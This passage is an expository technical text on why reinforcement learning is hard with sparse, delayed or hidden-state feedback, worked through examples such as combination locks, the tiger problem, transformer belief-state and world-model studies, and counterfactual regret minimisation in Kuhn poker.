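All these guarantees compare the learner with the best fixed choice, which may be a poor standard if conditions keep changing. Suppose a lender wants to know what share of today's applicants would default, and the true share moves up or down at random by half a percentage point each quarter. If loans take three years to resolve, her newest complete results are for applicants from twelve quarters ago, and the share has typically drifted by about 1.7 points (0.5 × √12) since then.

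Delay can also distort the results that have arrived so far. The bounds for a fixed distribution assume that the length of a delay does not depend on the outcome. In lending, defaults tend to be known before repayments, because a borrower may default on a three-year loan within months but makes the last payment only in the third year. If nobody repays early, every loan settled in the first year is a default, and a program that learned only from those loans would conclude that nobody repays.

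The lender can correct for this by counting open loans as partial evidence. She can also react faster to drift by watching early signs, such as a missed first payment. But the link between early signs and final results may change too, and she would again find out years later.

### Finding any reward at all

In other tasks feedback is prompt but almost always indicates failure. The standard example is a *combination lock*. An agent chooses left or right at each of 20 steps. Only one sequence opens the lock and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences, so an agent that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average. Each extra step doubles that number.

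The lock becomes much easier to open if a counter shows how many steps the agent has got right. In this version, a wrong choice ends the attempt, and the reward still comes only at the end. The agent tries left at the first step, and if the counter doesn't move, it goes right next time. It then repeats the steps it knows and tests the next one. This takes at most 40 attempts for a lock with 20 steps. For a lock with 30 steps, it takes at most 60, compared with about a billion if the agent chooses at random.

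The counter helps only if the agent uses it to decide what to try. An agent that keeps choosing at random until it gets a reward still needs a million attempts, and so does one that can't see the counter. Many real tasks fall between these cases. A student writing a proof can see every line she has written, but she can't be certain which lines will help her finish it.

### Working out which step mattered

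Rewards can also be plentiful but hard to trace to their causes. Suppose a task has H steps, and the right action at each step earns one point and the wrong one earns nothing, but the learner sees only the total. *Policy-gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, handle this statistically by making actions in episodes with above-average totals more likely and actions in below-average episodes less likely.

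A good first action raises the total by one point however long the episode is. While the learner is still choosing at random, the other steps make the total vary with a standard deviation of about √H/2. After n episodes, the learner can compare the average total following each of the two first actions, and the standard error of the difference is about √(H/n). The learner needs about 4H episodes for the one-point difference to be twice its standard error.

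That means 80 episodes for a task with 20 steps and 8,000 for one with 2,000 steps. Because each episode is also longer, the total number of steps rises from 1,600 to 16 million, so a task a hundred times longer needs ten thousand times as much experience. The learner can use the same episodes to judge every step, but at this level of precision it would still favour the wrong action at about 45 of the 2,000 steps. If it saw the points for each step, it would need to try each action only once.

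Older reinforcement-learning systems often reduced this noise with a *value function*, a model that predicts the reward that will follow each state, so the learner can discount luck at other steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, notes that value functions have performed poorly on language models. Developers get better results from simple policy gradients. A common version samples several attempts at the same problem and subtracts their average reward from the reward for each attempt. This removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, but every token in an attempt still gets the same credit.

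### How much a pass or fail can teach

Information theory limits how much information a learner can get from such a reward. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.08 bits when it is 1 in 100, and 0.011 bits when it is 1 in 1,000. At that last rate, a thousand attempts yield about 11 bits in total. The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a model that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 also gets only 0.011 bits per attempt for correcting its remaining errors.

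The combination lock illustrates the formula. Specifying one sequence out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits. A random attempt gives about 0.00002 bits, so a million attempts give about 21. With a visible counter, each test of a direction at a new step has even odds of success and gives one bit, so 20 tests are enough to identify the combination.

In *pre-training*, the first and broadest stage of building a language model, the model predicts each token of a text and then receives the correct one. Toby Ord compares this with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A token can carry at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that it carries about 3 once the model can predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, so it gets less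 than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks that AI agents could then do, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. By these estimates, reinforcement learning supplies between 30,000 and 3 million times less information per token than pre-training.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, supports the idea that reinforcement learning changes a model relatively little. It tested *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In supervised training, small add-ons did worse than full training when the dataset was too large for them. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even the smallest add-on did as well as full training. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits of information, while the smallest add-on had three million adjustable numbers.

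This result fits the information argument but doesn't test it strictly. Each of those numbers can store several bits, so the add-on had far more capacity than the argument implies it needed. A stricter test would be to shrink the add-on until it could hold fewer bits than the rewards supplied, then check whether learning got worse.

### Whether a few bits are enough

A reward that carries little information can still be valuable. Ord points out that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of what pre-training teaches, such as the exact wording of a careless online comment, is of little use. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that every bit of a pass/fail reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of the signal in next-token prediction concerns incidental wording, which acts as noise. The post cites the experience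 that a model improves more through reinforcement learning than through imitating its own successful attempts token by token, even though imitation should work much better if only the number of bits mattered.

This defence weakens as the skill gets rarer. If a model now succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, making it succeed every time means selecting one possibility in 1,000, so about 10 bits are enough to make the rare skill reliable. At 0.011 bits per attempt, collecting them takes roughly 900 attempts, which a computer can manage easily. If the model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the selection takes only 30 bits, but collecting them takes about a billion attempts.

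Some knowledge also takes too many bits to learn from rewards. Matching 50,000 unfamiliar words to 50,000 meanings takes about 700,000 bits, not counting grammar. That is over twice the maximum that Thinking Machines' run of 320,000 attempts could provide. According to the blog post, too, reinforcement learning can't teach a language from scratch and works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. Developers therefore often add a stage called *mid-training* before they start giving rewards. In this stage, the model learns to predict examples of the kind of work they want.

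The objection therefore refutes the claim that few bits mean little improvement. The main constraint is still that the learner must already produce the desired behaviour often enough to be rewarded for it.

### Making rewards more frequent

Trainers can reward progress as well as success, but a poorly designed bonus changes the task. A delivery robot that earns a point for every metre it moves towards a door can collect points indefinitely by stepping back and forth. *Potential-based reward shaping* prevents this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The robot then loses as many points stepping back as it gained stepping forward.

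Over an episode, everything between the first and last states cancels, and the additions come to the last potential minus the first. If all episodes start in the same state and all end with a potential of zero, shaping changes every total by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best. (When later rewards count for less, the designer discounts Φ(s′) by the same factor.)

In the lock with a counter, the potential could be the share of steps solved. The eighth correct step then earns 0.05 immediately, while a wrong choice after seven correct ones gives a reward of −0.35. The rewards still total 0 for a failed attempt and 1 for a successful one. Shaping therefore helps learners that update their estimates after each step, but not those that use only an episode's total. The designer must also know what counts as progress. The ideal potential of a state is the reward that the best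 policy would collect from there, which is much of what the learner is trying to find out.

*Return redistribution* tries to learn from experience which steps deserve credit for a reward. In a method called RUDDER, a network learns to predict the final reward from the record of an episode so far, and each step gets credit for the change it makes to the prediction. If a robot's predicted chance of delivering a parcel rises from 30 to 90 per cent when it picks up a key, that step earns 0.6 of the reward. But the network needs successes to learn from. If no episode has succeeded, it predicts zero at every step and gives none of them credit. It may also credit a step that tends to accompany success without causing it.

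Another option is to judge each step directly. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had people mark every reasoning step in a model's solutions to maths problems, then trained a second model, a *verifier*, to predict the marks. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8 per cent compared with a verifier trained on final answers alone.

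Later theoretical results differ on whether step-level rewards are necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under standard assumptions about data coverage (roughly, that the data already contain enough of the behaviour a good policy needs), learning from outcomes multiplies the data required only by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. But *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learners that collect their own data, proves that the factor can grow exponentially. For 20 steps, the factor could be 400 (20²) in the first case and about a million (2²⁰) in the second. A language model that already solves some of its training problems is closer to the first case, which may be why simple outcome rewards have worked so well on such models.

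Jia and colleagues also show that step-level rewards don't always need human judges. A trainer can have the model finish a solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. If 20 per cent of the attempts succeed from before the step and 60 per cent from after it, the reward for the step is the difference, 0.4. With 100 attempts from each point, judging one step takes 200 attempts. The method works only if a program can check the final answer.

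A *curriculum* instead orders tasks by difficulty, ideally so that the learner passes about half of them and gets close to one bit from each attempt. To teach the lock without a counter, a trainer could start the agent one step from the end, then two steps, then three. The agent has one new choice to work out at each stage, so 40 attempts are again enough. This only works if the trainer can place the agent near the end, which is possible in many simulators but not when training someone to build a successful company.

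*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, discusses a newer approach called *on-policy self-distillation*. After a long session, a model has a record of its errors and discoveries in its *context*, the text it can refer to as it works. Training then pushes a copy without that record to make the same token-by-token predictions. This gives the copy a signal at every token without needing a final score. But the copy can learn only what the first model worked out during the session, including any wrong lessons. The signal also becomes less useful once the copy makes a mistake that the first model would have avoided.

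### Is a long task hard in itself?

Longer episodes clearly make learning harder for a learner that sees only the outcome. Theorists have asked whether this is also true when the learner sees every state and reward. Jiang and Agarwal, in *Open Problem* (2018), observed that the best guarantees at the time hardly depended on the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode, and suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty. Most results assumed that no single step could earn more than 1/H. They expected the number of episodes needed to grow as a power of H if only the total reward had to stay below 1, which would let one late step earn everything.

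Zanette and Brunskill, in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019), showed that the part of the regret that dominates in the long run does not depend on the horizon. In 2020 Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a method that needs a number of episodes that grows only as the cube of log H. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the dependence on H completely. This is possible because a long episode in an environment with few states keeps returning to the same states, so longer episodes supply more data. For example, a 1,000-step episode with only ten states must revisit some of them many times.

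Li and colleagues' guarantee is far from practical, because the number of episodes it requires grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, two actions and an accuracy of 0.1, it requires about 10¹⁸ episodes if the unspecified constants equal 1. If the learner can restart from any state, as a simulator might allow, the figure drops to about 16 billion batches of H steps. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) removed the exponential growth even without such restarts.

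All these theorems are stated in episodes instead of steps, and assume the number of states stays fixed as episodes get longer. In the lock, each extra step adds a new state. A language model's state is the whole text so far. It therefore never returns to an earlier state within an episode, and the number of possible texts multiplies with every token. Length alone may not make a task hard, but long tasks usually bring new situations as well as more steps.

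### Longer episodes in language-model training

Developers have extended their training episodes anyway. In a 2025 experiment on maths problems, Thinking Machines limited attempts to 8,192 tokens. During training, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and backtrack from mistakes. The company notes that the limit held back performance. Ord reports that the first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and that the May 2025 version used about 23,000. By July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* described attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens as common, with strong gains sometimes appearing after as few as ten training updates.

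These reports show that long episodes don't prevent learning when the model starts out capable. They don't isolate the effect of length, because the models, tasks and computing power also changed. The blog post also describes how tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that learns from them can make this kind of training collapse.

Training on short episodes would save compute if the skills carried over to long ones. The essay on learning on the job quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it on long ones. The essay takes this as a hint that training on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, but says this may read too much into the remark.

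Simulated tasks let developers run thousands of attempts in parallel, but real projects rarely allow that many. A model that learned only from the success or failure of month-long projects, one at a time, would receive at most 12 bits a year.

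## When can a model work out a state it cannot see?

A learner with prompt and frequent rewards can still fail because it cannot identify the situation it is in. For example, the operator of the sealed gearbox cannot see the bearing but must decide each morning whether to stop the machine.

### Acting on a belief

A POMDP describes such a task with a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of observations. At each step, the agent receives any reward and an observation whose probability depends on the current state. The agent then picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The hidden state may include which of several environments the agent is in.

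One observation rarely settles the state, so a good policy has to use the whole history. The agent can compress this history into a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. If b(s) is the old belief in state s, the new belief in state s′ after action a and observation o is proportional to

P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states. The sum allows for what may have changed since the last observation, and the first factor weighs each state by how well it explains the new one.

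Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the bearing is worn, and a good bearing wears out on 5 per cent of days. By the next morning, the chance that it is worn is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent. A worn bearing rattles on 60 per cent of days and a good one on 10 per cent. If she hears a rattle, her estimate rises to (0.145 × 0.6) / (0.145 × 0.6 + 0.855 × 0.1), or about 50 per cent, and if she doesn't, it falls to about 7 per cent.

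The standard teaching example is the *tiger problem*. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. It can open a door or listen, and listening gives the tiger's correct side 85 per cent of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" becomes (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85. A second sound from the left raises this to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, while a sound from the right would return it to 0.5. The order of the sounds doesn't matter, so the agent only has to remember how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

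Suppose the treasure is worth 10 points, meeting the tiger costs 100, and each act of listening costs 1.

| Lead of one side, in sounds | Belief that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | −45.0 |
| **1** | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| **2** | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| **3** | 0.995 | 9.4 |

With a lead of two, opening the door gains an average of 6.7 points, but listening until the lead is three gains 7.8, after subtracting the points lost by listening to the extra sounds. The best policy is therefore to wait for a lead of three, which takes about four sounds on average. An agent that responded only to the latest sound could never be more than 85 per cent sure when it opened a door, and would lose points on average.

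### Planning with a known model

The agent in this example knows every probability from the start, so it only has to *plan*, or compute the best policy. Even this can take a lot of computation. With three actions and two possible sounds, a plan for ten steps has to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories, so there are 3¹⁰²³ plans, or about 10⁴⁸⁸. The tiger problem has a shortcut because its belief is a single number, but no known fast method works for every POMDP.

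In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a finite horizon is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe the hardest of these problems take exponential time. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that some questions about an infinite horizon are *undecidable*. For example, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

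These results apply to exact answers in the worst case, and engineers often find good approximate policies. The results also cover only computational difficulty, which more data would not reduce, because the agent already has all the information that data could provide about how the environment works.

### A lock without a counter

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn them as well as plan, and the difficulty of learning is measured by the number of episodes it takes. The combination lock shows how much planning and learning can differ in difficulty. Planning is trivial for someone who knows the combination, who just enters it, while someone who doesn't know it needs at most 40 attempts to open the 20-step lock with a counter.

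Without the counter, the hidden state at each step is whether every choice so far has been right, and the agent sees the same thing in either case until the last step. Each failed attempt rules out only one of the 1,048,576 sequences. If every sequence is equally likely to be correct, the chance of success within n attempts is at most n/1,048,576, whatever order the agent tries them in. A 50 per cent chance of success takes at least 524,288 attempts.

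This argument applies to every algorithm, even one with unlimited memory and computing power. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) and Jin and colleagues (2020) used locks of this kind to prove that the number of episodes needed to learn a POMDP can grow exponentially with the horizon. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* that two hidden states per step are enough to cause this.

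### When observations reveal enough

Liu, Chung and colleagues showed that learning becomes feasible if observations always carry some information about the state. Their *emission matrix* gives the probability of each observation (row) in each hidden state (column). When the agent listens in the tiger problem, the columns are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). The *weakly revealing* condition requires the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least some positive number α. This value is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a difference between two beliefs.

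For example, certainty that the tiger is on the left is the belief (1, 0), and certainty that it is on the right is (0, 1). These beliefs differ by (1, −1), and the probabilities they give to the two sounds differ by (0.7, −0.7), so α can be as high as 0.7. If listening were right only 55 per cent of the time, α could be no higher than 0.1. At 50 per cent, α would be zero, and the agent would be in the same position as with the lock.

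The condition also has to hold for mixtures of states. Suppose a tiger behind the left or right door always makes a sound on its own side, while a tiger pacing between the doors makes left and right sounds equally often. These three states have different sound probabilities. But if the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, a single sound has the same probabilities as if it were pacing. Two sounds in a row can tell these cases apart, because only a pacing tiger ever produces one of each. A multi-step version of the condition therefore requires the observations over m steps, taken together, to distinguish between mixtures of states.

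Liu, Chung and colleagues' learning algorithm keeps every candidate model of the environment that explains the data almost as well as the best one. In each episode, it picks the candidate that predicts the highest reward and follows its best policy. The agent does well if that prediction is accurate. Otherwise, the observations will tend to differ from what the candidate predicts, and the algorithm can eventually discard it. In the lock without a counter, a wrong candidate makes the same predictions as the right one until the final step, so the agent learns very little from each failure.

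They proved that, under the single-step condition, regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, times a factor polynomial in the horizon, 1/α and the numbers of states, actions and observations. They also proved that some dependence on α is unavoidable. With A actions and H steps, some tasks need a number of episodes at least proportional to the smaller of 1/(αH) and A^(H−1).

*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought these limits much closer together. In the table, S is the number of hidden states, O is the number of observations, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and the horizon, and assume there are many more observations than states.

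| | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that some tasks need | Best growth of regret over T episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step reveals the state** | S²OA / (α²ε²) | S√O·A / (α²ε²) | √T |
| **m steps reveal the state** | S²OAᵐ / (α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)√O·A^(m−1) / (α²ε²) | T^(2/3) |

Both columns of episodes contain 1/α², so by these formulas, lowering the accuracy of listening from 85 to 55 per cent would multiply the episodes needed by 49. With ten hidden states and 100 observations, the two single-step limits still differ by a factor of 100.

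Learning is harder when the state takes several steps to reveal, because getting informative observations may require actions that earn little reward. Chen and colleagues show that regret then grows at least as T^(2/3), the same rate as for the spam filter that took a loss on every check. The number of hidden states, S, also matters more. If the agent can see the state, going from ten states to a thousand means learning takes about 100 times as much data. In the multi-step case, the same increase multiplies the S^1.5 term by 1,000.

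These polynomial guarantees can still be impractical. A machine with 50 parts, each good or worn, has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so even a requirement proportional to S is too large to meet. Liu, Chung and colleagues' algorithm also takes exponential computing time in the worst case. Handling such a machine requires exploiting more structure than these theorems assume, such as parts that wear out independently.

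### Belief states inside transformers

Developers of language models use none of these algorithms. They train a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to predict the next token, without telling it that hidden states exist. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a network learns to track beliefs anyway.

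They generated training sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which are like POMDPs without actions. Because they had designed these processes, they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's *activations* (its internal numbers).

The first process had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs for this process form a fractal. The team applied a probe to the 64 activations at each position in the network's final layer and found the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce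 the fractal from arbitrary data.

The second process tested whether the network tracked more than it needed to predict the next token. The process repeatedly generates two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network must still remember the first bit to predict the third.

This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs and compared them with the distances between the correct beliefs. The fit had an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore represented differences between beliefs that affect only later predictions, although the probe recovered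 these differences only when it used activations from all the network's layers.

These processes had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or ordinary language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress it. The experiment also shows only that the information is present in the network, since Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it to update its beliefs.

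### Hidden facts and impossible streets

A hidden fact can also stay the same throughout training while the evidence for it is spread across many documents. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on documents that gave distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. Without writing out any reasoning, the models could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document identified it. This inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts.

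In this case the distances determine the city's location. One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two points, and a third usually leaves one. A model could still repeat the training data accurately by storing each distance separately, so the result shows that training sometimes leads a model to work out locations even when the task doesn't require it.

Another experiment from 2024, by Vafa and different colleagues, was less encouraging. They trained transformers on New York taxi routes, written as sequences of turns. The models almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' output, it contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others. The models also did much worse when forced to take detours. They often treated two routes to the same junction differently,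 even though both should allow the same onward journeys.

### What Othello models carry over

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test of whether a model relies on the hidden state when it learns something new. In one application, they trained models on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, without showing them the board. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

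The researchers then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and unrelated answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards.

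The model was worse at keeping boards apart when they had the same legal moves. The second score was 0.46 for those boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. A transformer without the earlier training on games scored 0.84 overall for keeping boards apart, so learning to predict moves seems to have taught the model to group boards by their legal moves.

This appears to conflict with Shai and colleagues' finding, since boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns from a few examples. The earlier training also helped with other tasks. When the researchers trained the transformer to predict which player had more pieces, it was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch.

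### Orbits without Newton's law

The same paper applied the test to planets. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between bodies, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to falling objects and tides, which ellipses don't describe.

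Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. The predicted forces were poor. In a larger version with about 10,000 solar systems, they used *symbolic regression* to search for a short formula that fitted the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the planet's mass and not on its distance from the star.

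A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression on its output recovered Newton's law, so the small number of examples didn't make the task impossible. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the strength of the force can't be worked out from the orbit alone. In the larger version, however, the researchers gave the model two true force values from each test system, which is enough to fix the scale.

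They also gave three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten force values from each of five orbits and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. This was a small test of models that their developers have since replaced, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed what the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to read.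 After further training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05.

They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where information about speed and distance weakened while information about mass survived. They blame narrow data, because every example used in the further training had a star of the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it doesn't explain the strange formulas from the larger version, where Vafa, Chang and colleagues drew star masses from a wide range.

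Further training can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, no network had learned to predict the next state well. A probe on the best network's activations estimated energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Further training of the whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the answer during the test.

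One team uses a probe, which shows whether a researcher who already knows what force is can find it in the network. The other trains the network further, which shows whether the network uses it in a new task and is closer to how people adapt these models in practice. A probe can find force in a network that does not use it in the new task.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the design of the original model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Such a model has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained model's token representations with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that represents space this poorly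 would struggle to calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on it.

They built transformers that used the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training fixed this, because the model learned to handle imperfect inputs. They then varied how many past positions the model received and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity.

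| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| **100** | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model appears to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to do this well, but if they are a short time apart, they give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to predict the next position using Newton's laws. The model restricted to two positions learned a precise representation of the force.

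Internò and colleagues' probe achieved a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.83. The force could be estimated even more accurately from the model that tracked ellipses, so the probe's success would be unsurprising even if the original model had learned something closer to Kepler's description than to Newton's.

The restricted model did not discover the law by itself either. The researchers knew that two positions were enough because they already knew Newton's mechanics, and they knew to look for a force. They also used a simpler task, in which every planet orbited the same sun and the interval between positions was constant.

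### Why good prediction isn't enough

The model given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented force precisely. Errors in two noisy positions strongly affect an estimate of velocity, but errors partly cancel when a model fits an ellipse to 100 positions. Training rewards only accurate prediction, so it favoured fitting an ellipse.

More orbits of the same kind would not necessarily change this. For a single planet going round a much heavier star, Newton's law implies an ellipse, so both descriptions give the same future positions. Data containing only such orbits can't determine which description a model should use. The choice then depends on things such as how the engineers encode positions and how much of the past the model is given. Othello is different, because its rules make every earlier move matter eventually. A perfect predictor would need to track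 the board, but a model can get 99.9 per cent of its moves right and still treat some different boards as the same.

This matters when the task changes, as it did when the taxi models had to handle detours, but not to someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month. The original orbit model was trained on simulations in which planets didn't attract one another. If the simulations had included a second planet heavy enough to disturb the first, the first planet's path would not have been an exact ellipse, and a model that only fitted ellipses would have made errors that training could correct. The model might then have learned the force law, or a separate correction for each kind of disturbance in the data.

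## Why do machines win at poker and Stratego despite the hidden cards and pieces?

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces so that the opponent can see their positions but not their identities. Players reveal a piece's rank only when it fights, and they usually win by capturing the enemy flag. Each side has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. In Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, each player holds one of 1,326 possible pairs of hidden cards. Programs now beat the best human players at both games, so hidden information alone does not stop a machine from learning a task.

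Poker and Stratego are harder than listening for a tiger in one respect, because the evidence about the hidden state comes from an opponent who wants to mislead.

### Why a position has no fixed value

A chess program can give every position a value that depends only on the board. *Kuhn poker*, a miniature game with three cards (jack, queen and king), shows why this fails when cards are hidden. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player can bet another chip or check (decline to bet). After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can bet, and the first then folds or calls. If both check, the higher card wins.

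Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first has bet, as she always does with a king. If she never bets with a jack, he loses one more chip by calling than by folding. If she always bets with a jack, calling is better than folding by one chip on average, because he wins the three chips in the pot half the time and loses his call the other half. His card and the pot are the same in both cases. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that the value of a decision depends on the players' policies up to that point, including what they would have done with other cards.

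The example also shows why she has to randomise. If she always bluffs with the jack, he should always call, and if she never does, he should always fold. But if she bets with one jack for every three kings, a call wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip the other three quarters, so on average he does equally well by calling or folding.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the first player keeps to her equilibrium strategy and the second abandons his, he can't do better, so she can't do worse. She doesn't need to know how he plays. She isn't guaranteed a profit, though, and in Kuhn poker the first player loses an eighteenth of a chip per hand on average even with perfect play.

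### Learning to bluff from regret

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the method behind the first poker programs to beat top professionals, finds an equilibrium by playing both sides. It repeats three steps:

1. At every decision point, the program calculates what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy.
2. It subtracts what its own current mix of actions earns. The difference is the action's regret for that pass, and the program adds it to a running total.
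3. On the next pass, it plays each action in proportion to its total, treating negative totals as zero.

The table follows the first player's opening decision with a jack. On the first pass, both players make every choice by coin toss. Betting wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when he calls, so it averages −0.5. Checking averages −1.25. Choosing between them by coin toss therefore averages −0.875, and the regret for betting is −0.5 − (−0.875) = 0.375.

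| Pass | Share of jacks she bets | Result of betting | Result of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| **2** | 100% | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

After the first pass, only betting has a positive total, so she bluffs every time on the second. By then the opponent has also updated and calls every bet with a queen or king, so each bluff loses two chips. The totals are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, so on the third pass she bluffs with 37.5 per cent of her jacks. The strategy keeps swinging, but its average over all passes approaches an equilibrium in which she bets her jacks at most a third of the time and her kings three times as often.

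At later decision points, the program weights each result by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead there. If the opponent bets all her kings and a third of her jacks, the king counts three times as much as the jack when the program decides whether to call with a queen. These weights amount to a belief about the hidden card. They leave out the program's own earlier choices, so it keeps learning about situations it currently avoids.

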